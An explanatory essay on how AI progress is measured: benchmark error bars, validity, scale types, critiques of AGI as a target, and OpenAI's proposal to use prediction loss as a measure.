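# Measuring progress in AI: do higher benchmark scores and larger models mean more capable systems?

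## What a benchmark score is and what counts as progress

Companies and researchers usually report progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as a higher benchmark score or a larger training run. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI models. A training run is the computation that produces a model. Benchmark scores and the size of training runs are fairly easy to measure. Capability, meaning what a model can do across a whole class of situations rather than on one sample of them, is harder to measure. How well scores and training run size indicate capability depends on how developers build a model and how testers score it.

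### Building and testing a model

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text one piece at a time. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and a large model has billions of them. Developers set these numbers in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next piece more probable. The software repeats this across a very large collection of text. Developers track the result with loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing what pretraining produces.

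In the later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training software rewards successful answers or actions. For example, a programming exercise may come with automatic tests, and the software rewards code that passes them. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the skills models learn through reinforcement learning include solving science problems, writing code and behaving as assistants. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, so it doesn't measure what a model gains there. Dividing training into two stages is a simplification. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), who trained more than 100 small models from scratch to compare the effects of each stage, count four. They add continued pretraining on further text and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples.

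Testing the finished model requires items (the questions or tasks), a scoring rule and a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and budget with which the model runs. The scoring rule alone can change how systems rank. *GSO* and *SWE-fficiency* are two benchmarks that test whether AI systems can make existing software run faster. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares how they rank eight systems with public results on both. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.45, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and −1 a reversed one. Rescoring the *SWE-fficiency* outputs with a pass mark in the style of *GSO* raised the correlation to 0.76, while applying the *SWE-fficiency* rule to the available *GSO* outputs lowered it to 0.24. Correlations based on eight systems are rough, but the outputs stayed the same, so the changes came from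 the scoring.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the surrounding software and inference compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering. These settings often differ from those in commercial products. A published score therefore reflects both the model and how it was run.

### Three claims that go by the name of progress

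People say that AI has progressed when a model is built with more parameters, more data, or more training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. They also say so when a benchmark score rises, or when a system can do a specific task that no earlier system could, such as finding the fault in a company's billing software without help.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A developer can use more compute and gain little capability, or gain capability without using more compute. The research group Epoch AI tries to estimate the contributions of compute and training software separately, because better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. A score can rise because the training data contained the test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination. A score can also stay flat while models improve. Freiesleben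 and Zezulka (2025) note in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, because a better model has almost no room to score higher.

Only the claim about a new ability concerns something a user would notice. It is also the only one that requires someone to write down what the system is supposed to do. The ability or outcome they write down is the target, which a measure of progress is meant to track.

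### What a score of 90% supports

Suppose a model correctly answers 900 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on tax law, and an accounting firm is considering letting it advise clients.

That 90% is partly luck, since a different 1,000 questions would have given a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, is then √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from roughly 88.1% to 91.9%.

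Suppose a rival model gets 92% on the same exam. If the two scores are treated as separate measurements, they differ by 2 points with a standard error of about 1.3, so chance could account for the gap. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question instead, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. If their results on individual questions correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the gap drops to about 0.9 points, and the rival's lead is just large enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Most announcements leave out the question-level results, so readers can't tell from the two scores alone whether the difference is significant.

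The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is often untrue. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands one passage will tend to miss several questions together, and allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A tax exam with ten questions on each of 100 imaginary clients would have the same weakness. Scores also vary by chance because models usually choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, notes that one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

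All of this arithmetic concerns a single, modest inference: from these 1,000 questions to more questions like them. The accounting firm needs several further steps. Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing from the theory of psychological and educational testing, set out the conditions under which each kind of step holds. Applied to the tax exam, with an extra row for the job itself, the chain looks like this:

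| Claim about the model | What the step to it assumes |
|---|---|
| It would get about 90% on further questions of the same kind | The model did not train on the exam questions; they are an independent random sample of their kind; there are enough of them |
| It would do about as well on other tax-law exams | Performance holds up when other people write the questions, in other formats and under other marking rules |
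| It knows tax law | The exams pose the problems that make up the subject, cover all its branches, and give marks for knowledge and not for spotting implausible options |
| It can do a tax adviser's job | The job consists mainly of what the exams test; the model can also manage the rest, such as asking about income the client forgot to mention; the firm's harness works as well as the tester's |
| The firm should give it the job | Its good advice is worth more than its errors cost; the errors do not fall mainly on one group of clients; no wider harm follows |

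The adviser's job has its own row because an exam subject and an occupation are different tasks, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such a chain of assumptions to a bridge, which can collapse if one span fails. Ten times as many exam questions would cut the standard error to 0.3 points but would provide no more support for the assumptions below the first row.

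In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk from late 2025, Reuel discusses GPQA, a benchmark of 448 expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it cited the model's 87% score on GPQA as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. A reader might conclude from the same score that the model can write a research paper, or that it can help with high-school homework. Reuel finds Anthropic's inference much too broad, since picking the right option in three sciences need not involve reasoning at all. The homework claim may well be true, but the score is weak evidence for it too, because helping a pupil involves explaining as well as answering. These are questions of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the test is named for.

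### From comparing methods to describing models

Freiesleben and Zezulka trace benchmarks to a funding problem at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Early AI researchers promised a great deal. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. After years of disappointment, DARPA wanted a way to tell whether anything had improved, and in the late 1980s it adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework. Every team worked on the same concrete problem with the same public training data, and evaluators scored the results on data the teams had not seen.

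With the training data held equal, a better score was evidence of a better method. The best-known case is ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points, and between 2010 and 2015 the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. Other researchers adopted the technique and trained networks of the same general design for their own purposes, so how well AlexNet itself would label photographs outside the contest hardly mattered.

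The evidence supports that use of benchmarks rather well. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new ImageNet test photographs by the original procedure and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order, as Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate*. Other researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When they trained the main model designs of the period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The essay concludes that benchmarks have produced reliable rankings but not reliable scores. Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase (2025) explain in *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* that a distortion affecting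 every method equally doesn't change their order, but a claim about what one fixed model can do requires the score itself to be right.

Large language models made the second kind of statement more prominent. Salaudeen, in *What Benchmarks Really Measure*, describes the change in three steps. Researchers used to train an algorithm for one task and ask whether it beat other algorithms at that task. Then they adapted a pretrained model to each new task and asked whether it made a good foundation. Now they prompt a single finished model across a wide range of tasks and ask whether it is a general-purpose reasoner. What was being tested also became vaguer. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, contrast the recognition of handwritten digits with present-day benchmarks for "reasoning" and "harmlessness".

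Even the rankings became less reliable. Developers now train on huge collections of text from the internet, and outsiders do not know what each model has seen. The Max Planck essay compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed and a stronger one has not. It suggests giving every model the same practice material before the test, which restores some of the old control over training data. Testers also now combine scores from many tasks into one ranking instead of using a single task. On popular benchmarks of this type, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

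The larger difficulty is that nobody can list in advance what a general-purpose model will have to do. Church and Alonso (2024), in *Emerging trends*, compare such a model to a microprocessor, which its makers must evaluate without knowing which programs it will run or on what inputs. In Paul's terms (*Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*), ranking methods requires only a reliable test, meaning one that gives consistent results, while a claim about capability requires evidence that performance carries over to situations outside the benchmark. The ImageNet studies provide evidence of reliability for image classifiers trained on common data, but they don't support claims about capability.

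### Who relies on the answer

Forecasters extend benchmark trends into the future and look for changes in speed, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does with four measures. If scores rise faster than the abilities they are meant to measure, the forecast will overstate future abilities. The problem is more immediate for buyers. Many organisations that adopt AI have no evaluation staff and rely on ready-made tests, and *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) observes that these tests rarely address the questions the organisations care about.

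Developers use benchmark scores to guide training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some also use capability assessments to help decide whether to develop or release a model. Benchmarks can also affect a model's legal status. Reuel points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists them among the indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk, a finding that brings additional obligations.

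Misreading a benchmark score harms developers, companies and regulators to different degrees. Koyejo observes that a developer who pursues a false gain during training mostly loses a training cycle. A company that doubts a score can run a pilot before committing. A regulator has no such trial period, often has to act on public evidence gathered before a system is in use, and deals with firms that have a strong incentive to optimise for any test named in a rule.

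## Arguments about the target progress should be measured against

The accounting firm in the tax example knows what it wants, which is sound advice for its clients. Critics have complained for years that the AI field reports larger training runs and higher scores without any such purpose in view. Put together, their complaints make the following argument, which none of them states in quite this form:

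1. A change in AI systems counts as progress only relative to a target.
2. Developers report scale and scores either with no lasting target or with "general" intelligence as the target.
3. General intelligence has no agreed definition precise enough for anyone to check whether a system has come closer to it.
4. No finite test can stand in for it.
5. Therefore a larger training run or a higher score, as developers usually report it, does not show progress.

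### Improvement without a target

Some improvements can be judged without choosing a target. If a new model does everything its predecessor did at least as well, and a few things better, it is the better model for anyone who wants those things done. But when gains come with losses, or when the new model is better but slower and more expensive, someone has to weigh one against the other. Even on the narrow task of making software run faster, using a different pass mark changed how eight systems ranked, although their outputs stayed the same.

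Averaging over everything does not avoid the choice. He (2026), in *tufazip*, quotes a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Turning this into a number requires a decision about how much each environment counts, and Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simpler ones. The rule is precise, but it has nothing to do with what people want done. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, cite "universal intelligence" of this kind as a case of presenting a choice about values as a technical matter. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

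Research can also proceed without a target for a while. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on a distinction between exploratory research, which looks for insight in unfamiliar areas, and confirmatory research, which tests an existing hypothesis. A researcher who wants to see what a new training method does is exploring and needs no target. They complain that AI papers often present exploration as confirmation that a method is an improvement. The premise that progress needs a target therefore holds for most announcements of progress, though not for all useful work.

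### What developers say they are aiming at

In 2018 OpenAI described its goal, AGI, in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports from December 2024, cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, an agreement with Microsoft specified that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it developed systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed prediction loss as a common measure for comparing developers and informing safety standards. His proposal has a different purpose from the two definitions, but all three are measures of how far the company has come, and a system could advance on one without advancing on the others. Profits, for instance, also depend on prices and competitors.

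The tests change even faster than the goals. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) examines the benchmarks that developers highlight when they release models. It found that 63.2% of these benchmarks were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The second group is part of the first, so about a quarter of the benchmarks appeared in more than one release but were highlighted by only one developer. Only the 36.8% highlighted by more than one developer could support a comparison between developers.

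Companies may have good reasons to change which tests they highlight. A saturated benchmark is of little use, and a company that starts selling a coding assistant has reason to add coding tests. A company can also replace a test without changing what it is trying to measure. But it can also run many tests and highlight the ones on which its model did well. The percentages don't show which of these explanations applies. They do show that readers can't follow most highlighted tests from one company to another, and can't follow many of them even from one release to the next. Without a stated target, readers can't judge whether a new test measures the same thing as the one it replaced.

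### Finite tests and general ability

When a company does name the goal it is making progress toward, that goal can be far removed from what the benchmark tests. In 2021 Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English-language tasks, and called this an important milestone toward general AI. Raji, Bender and colleagues give this as an example of a claim that no benchmark could support in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021).

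Raji and colleagues take their title from a 1974 children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for carrots, a room for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors. They argue that researchers assembled "general" benchmarks similarly. The makers of GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing, awkward file formats and too little room for improvement. The main tasks were two on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference. Nobody had set out to map the skills that understanding a language requires, and the collection barely covered negation or how context changes what a speaker means.

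ImageNet, the photograph-sorting contest, took its categories almost unchanged from WordNet, an English word database built by other researchers for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the photographs came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Raji and colleagues argue that collecting more data would not solve the problem, because the collection would still be incomplete.

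They object to such tests as "specific, finite and contextual", but finiteness matters least of the three. Pollsters learn about a country from a thousand people, and Miller's standard errors rest on the same logic. But sampling needs a population to draw from. A pollster can start from a list of voters, whereas nobody has a list of the tasks that make up general language understanding, so GLUE's tasks were not a sample from any defined population. The premise about finite tests therefore holds for general ability when nobody has defined it, but not for a broad set of tasks that someone has written down. An arbitrary sample might still be informative if a model's performance on very different tasks rose and fell together, but that would need evidence.

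The critics acknowledge that history counts partly against them. ImageNet, despite its accidental categories, was essential to the rise of modern neural networks, and researchers first demonstrated the success of BERT, a breakthrough in language models, on GLUE. Tests without a defensible target helped researchers find methods that proved useful for much else. This fits the evidence that benchmarks rank methods well, but it doesn't mean that a score measures how much a system understands. In an example Raji and colleagues borrow from the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but anyone sorting mushrooms to eat wants 99% or more. An average of the two results would be useful for neither task.

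Raji and colleagues would reserve benchmarks for concrete tasks with a known context. For wider questions they recommend other methods, such as auditing a system, analyzing its errors, and removing parts of it to see what each contributes.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different target. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. His illustration is learning an unfamiliar game from a few examples.

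Suppose two programs play a new board game equally well, one after ten million practice games and the other after only fifty games. A test of playing strength gives them the same score, but Chollet's definition puts the second far ahead if both began with the same knowledge. Without that condition, the second program might owe its skill to a winning strategy that its programmer wrote into it.

A larger training run usually gives a model more experience. If its scores rise for that reason, the model has gained skill but may be no more efficient at acquiring skills. Under Chollet's definition, more skill without more efficiency would not be progress. Contamination is the extreme case, in which the training data includes the test.

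Whether this is the right target depends on what the user needs. The accounting firm has no reason to care how many tax cases a model was trained on, as long as its advice is good. It would care if parliament passed a new tax law next month, because there would be few cases to train on. Efficiency matters for work with little or no training material, such as research or an unfamiliar company's internal software. For familiar work, the user is paying for skill. Chollet has identified a second thing worth measuring, and a report of progress should state whether it concerns skill or the efficiency of acquiring it.

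Chollet also built a set of puzzles, ARC, to measure this kind of ability. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that ARC does more good than harm. In their view, recent initiatives that define AGI through such benchmarks become another contest for the top score, followed by the press. This objection applies to how people use the puzzles, not to Chollet's definition.

### AGI as the goal of the field

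Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using AGI as the field's guiding goal. One reason is that researchers disagree about what "generality" means, which is easy to miss when they all use the same word. The paper lists eight meanings, including success on a variety of tasks, the capacity to learn any task, and the ability to handle different kinds of data. A system can be general in one of these senses and narrow in another. They also argue that incentives and hype can establish a goal that lacks scientific or social merit, and that appealing to generality lets developers postpone deciding what a system is for. They recommend replacing the single goal with many specific ones and involving more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

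One response is to define AGI better. Morris and colleagues (2023), for example, proposed graded levels of AGI like those for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work might avoid the problems they describe, but they would still drop AGI as a goal because people who adopt it usually want a single unifying vision for the field, and because the term attracts so much hype.

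These worries about how a field chooses its direction are reasonable, but they are weaker as objections to using AGI as a measure of progress. A precise definition of AGI can serve as one measure among several, and excitement about the term doesn't make a written test harder to check. If the field must have one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which would be at least as hard to score. Their paper does establish that progress can't be measured against "AGI" if the term is left undefined.

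### The reply from prediction

One reply to the whole argument is that nobody needs to choose a target, because general methods bring many abilities at once. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a well-known version of the underlying idea in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observed that methods which exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human expertise, in fields such as chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. But these fields all came with a target, such as winning the game or transcribing a recording correctly. The essay is a good argument for general methods, but it doesn't show how to recognise progress without a target.

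Pachocki treats pretraining as training a compressor, a program that stores data in less space. He considers progress toward better compressors key to understanding the advances in AI.

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains why compressing text is equivalent to predicting it. If a model gave probability *p* to the piece of text that actually came next, storing that piece takes about −log₂ *p* bits, provided the decoder has the same model. A piece with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a piece with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. The average number of bits per piece over a text is the model's loss, apart from the choice of unit, so a model with lower loss can store the same text in fewer bits.

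Learning to predict text seems to bring other abilities with it because text records the results of many of them. Suppose a page contains "17 × 24 =" followed by the answer. A model that can predict only that a three-digit number comes next has to spread its probability evenly over 900 possibilities, which gives a loss of almost 10 bits (treating the number as one piece). A model that can multiply puts nearly all its probability on 408, so its loss is close to zero. The same reasoning applies to the last step of a proof or the line of code that fixes a bug.

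The record since 2022 gives the idea some support. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own test text, and the company's latest models have a loss below 0.8. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that as loss fell, the models became capable of fluent conversation, later of expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently of producing results on open mathematical problems. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that loss measures prediction and not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well loss still correlates with perceived performance.

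All of this matches abilities to losses after the fact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The objection is slightly unfair to past forecasters, because OpenAI had not published these losses before November 2026 and outsiders had no such scale to use. They have one now, but the first forecast on it is hard to test as reported. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which summarises Pachocki's essay, OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. In that wording the forecast names no ability, so almost any impressive result would confirm it.

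Such forecasts are also hard because loss is an average over every piece of text, and most pieces have nothing to do with any particular skill. If one piece in a million is the answer to a multiplication, a model that learns to multiply lowers its average loss by about a hundred-thousandth of a bit. Better guesses about punctuation could easily lower it more. A model can therefore gain an ability that matters a great deal to users with no visible change in loss, and a large fall in loss can come mainly from improvements that no user would notice.

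Another weakness of the reply is that much recent progress did not come from better prediction. OpenAI's losses changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training stages and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measures a similar effect in reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Among models with the same prediction loss, the score rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of these open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the measured improvement happened without lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds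 for the leading companies' private models. The figure might also overstate gains in real ability if developers aimed the later training at the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

Reinforcement learning, a large part of that later training, needs targets to determine which answers to reward. Someone must decide what counts as a correct proof or a working program.

Even loss depends on which text the model has to predict. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI measures loss on text from its own codebase. A model could improve on that text and improve much less at predicting medical notes. The choice of text may matter less than it seems, because Ivanov got similar results with losses on code, web text and miscellaneous training data. However, those results concern an overall trend, not any single skill.

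Loss also doesn't measure efficiency in Chollet's sense, because it ignores how much a model already knew and how much text it trained on. Some compression contests do count prior knowledge as part of the compressed size. In September 2026, an entry by He took second place on the Large Text Compression Benchmark by reducing a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 million, a total that had to include the decoder and everything the model had learned in advance. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would show part of what each improvement required.

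The reply is sound only as advice to developers that training a better predictor is a good way to get abilities nobody planned. A buyer who needs a particular ability, or a regulator worried about one, learns little from the model's loss.

### The reply that states a target

The other reply is to accept the criticism and define the target explicitly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, reading and writing, and long-term memory, taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score. Because the list is fixed, testers can debate whether a model has improved at a specific ability. The equal weights are still a choice, and an employer might well value memory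 far more than mental speed.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a shorter definition: an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, acknowledges that this leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite another criterion, from Chollet, who says we will have AGI when nobody can create tests that are easy for humans and impossible for AI any longer. This criterion has no fixed list of tasks on which to train a model, but whether an AI meets it depends partly on how inventive the test-writers are.

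| Target for AGI | How someone would check it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI, 2018) | Compare AI with workers across the economy | Work that nobody pays for |
| Can generate $100 billion in profits (reported agreement with Microsoft) | Estimate profits | Any particular ability |
| No test remains that is easy for humans and impossible for AI (Chollet) | Keep trying to write one | Tasks that most people find hard |
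| Matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Test each ability and add up the scores | Expertise beyond that of an educated adult |
| Equals most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer (Mollick) | Give it expert tasks in many fields | Physical work, dealing with people, most whole jobs |

A model can satisfy one row and fail another. Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, "almost" AGI. Asked to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year, the model screened 22 ideas. It chose a service that tells equipment sellers which local projects are getting funding, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce its first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of business students, but he stopped the trial before the business could operate. He thinks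 AI is probably not yet AGI if the term means consistently running a business without help.

Even this target leaves much to judgement, since no list defines "most tasks" and Mollick chose the tasks himself. In another trial, the model turned a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into a website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. Mollick found it hard to tell whether the problems came from a weakness in the model, a difference in taste, or a failure to specify what the website should be like.

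## Measurement theory and reviews of how benchmarks are built

Even after defining a target, such as sound tax advice or the abilities of a well-educated adult, researchers still need a test that tracks it. Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits such as intelligence or extraversion, which nobody can observe directly, and AI researchers have borrowed much of the vocabulary psychologists use.

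### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is an overall judgement about a test, based on several kinds of evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) set out the main ones in *Measuring what Matters*.

Content validity is the extent to which a benchmark's questions cover every important part of the ability it is meant to measure. GLUE had weak content validity because it barely tested negation. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bars calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model could do very well on AIME and still make mistakes with large numbers.

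Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the setting in which people will use the ability being tested. A benchmark in which a model shops on a mock website, following requests collected from real people, has more ecological validity than a quiz about online shopping. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts later performance. A medical licensing exam would have predictive validity if models that scored higher on it later made fewer mistakes with patients.

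Convergent validity means that a test's results agree with those of other tests of the same ability. *GSO* and *SWE-fficiency* show weak convergence because they give different results for which systems are best at speeding up software. Discriminant validity means that a test's scores do not vary with abilities it is not meant to measure. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% required answers in a structured format such as JSON, a strict notation for data. A model that solves a logic puzzle but misplaces a bracket may get no marks, in which case the logic score partly measures formatting. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately and letting models retry.

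An expert can judge content and ecological validity largely by reading the test. Other kinds of validity require data, such as scores on other tests or records of what happened after people started using the model. Predictive validity is especially hard to establish for a new benchmark because the outcomes it should predict have not happened yet.

### What a ten-point gain means

Depending on the type of scale it uses, even a valid test may show only that one model is better than another, not how much better.

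An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as much warming as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one length is twice another.

Types of scale differ in how they allow scores to be relabelled. An ordinal scale allows any increasing function, since the result carries the same information as the original. An interval scale allows only changes of the form *y* = *mx* + *c* with *m* positive, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a ratio scale allows only *y* = *mx* with *m* positive. A claim is meaningful if it stays true under every relabelling that the scale allows. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 90. Squaring the scores gives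 1,600, 2,500 and 8,100. The order is unchanged, but the second gap goes from four times the first to about six times the first. If the scores are only ordinal, neither ratio is more correct.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmark scores are in this position. A count of correct answers is on a ratio scale, since 20 correct answers are twice as many as 10. But people rarely care about the count. They care about an ability, which they have to infer in two steps, from the count to whatever the test measured and from that to the ability. Ranking people only requires each step to hold in general, so someone who beats you on a maths test is probably better at maths. Working out how much better they are requires both steps to be almost exact. Lewis considers it absurd to conclude from marks of 6/10 and 4/10 that one person is 50% better at maths.

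Benchmark results can depend heavily on the choice of questions. In an invented example, three models come out a year apart. Model A solves every school algebra problem and nothing harder. Model B also solves every problem in first-year university calculus. Model C solves all of these and half of the research-level problems. Two testers each write an exam of 100 questions. The first concentrates the questions around calculus, while the second draws most of them from school algebra and research-level problems.

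| | First exam: 20 algebra, 70 calculus, 10 research | Second exam: 40 algebra, 10 calculus, 50 research |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 40% |
| Model B | 90% | 50% |
| Model C | 95% | 75% |
| Gain from A to B | 70 points | 10 points |
| Gain from B to C | 5 points | 25 points |

Progress in the second year appears to nearly stop on the first exam but speed up on the second exam. B scores 4.5 times as high as A on one exam and 1.25 times as high on the other. The models are the same in both columns, so all of these differences come from the testers.

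Both exams put the models in the same order, but that is guaranteed here only because each model can do everything its predecessor could. If A were better at algebra and B at calculus, the order would also depend on the mix of questions. It is therefore fairly safe, though not certain, to conclude from a higher score that model B is better at mathematics. It is not safe to conclude that B is twice as capable or that progress is accelerating. The score may well have accelerated, and a forecaster can try to predict next year's score, but neither is a claim about the ability.

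The scoring rule can widen or narrow the gaps between models' scores as easily as the choice of questions can. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four. Under a lenient rule, a model gets credit for a family if it succeeds at least once in four tries, and under a strict rule, only if it succeeds all four times. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 98.5% and 100% under the lenient rule, a gap of 1.5 points, and between 18.6% and 92.4% under the strict one, a gap of about 74 points.

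If errors are independent, a model that is right 96% of the time will be right four times in a row about 85% of the time, and one that is right 98% of the time will do so about 92% of the time. A two-point gap in single-answer accuracy therefore becomes a gap of about seven points over four answers. Which measure is more useful depends on whether the user needs one good answer or an unbroken series of them.

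Lewis similarly argues that the same ten-point gain could be worth almost nothing in one field and a great deal in another, depending on where on the scale it falls. For an autopilot, only the last fraction of a percent may matter, because anything less reliable is equally useless. For scientific breakthroughs, even a low success rate could be transformative, and raising it further might add comparatively little.

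### Units that avoid the problem

The objection doesn't apply to a measurement whose unit is already what someone cares about. If a program cuts a job from six hours to three, the job takes half the time, and we can say so without assuming anything about the program's intelligence. The same is true of crashes per million miles or a company's costs. For this reason, Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress. What customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much it is worth to them, even if it doesn't show how much more capable the new model is.

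Yes-or-no milestones also avoid the objection. Whether any model can yet find the fault in a company's billing software is a question about one task, so answering it doesn't require measuring any distances.

Games are a special case, because being good at chess is almost the same as winning at chess. Rating systems turn results into odds of winning, and doubling those odds has a definite meaning. But a model that beats its rival in 999 of 1,000 coding contests is not a thousand times better at programming. Lewis points out that calling one player some number of times better than another is awkward even in chess, because the best programs never lose to people and few would call them infinitely better.

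Other measures have real units, but those units measure something slightly different from ability. Prediction loss is measured in bits, which show how well a model predicts. The time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, is measured in minutes or hours, and Lewis doubts that equal increases in it are equal increases in ability. For indices that combine many benchmarks, an assumed formula determines the intervals between scores.

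Lewis largely accepts that people can compare sizes without an exact scale. Nobody has a unit of democracy, but the gap between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, one can say that language models have changed more since 2019 than in the past month. Lewis's objection is serious when the differences are subtler, as with a slight bend in a trend line or whether one new release was a bigger advance than the last.

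Different benchmarks are likely to share some distortions, because testers tend to write questions that separate current models. A test that every model passes or every model fails is of little use. Combining many benchmarks might therefore average out their distortions less well than it would if testers worked independently.

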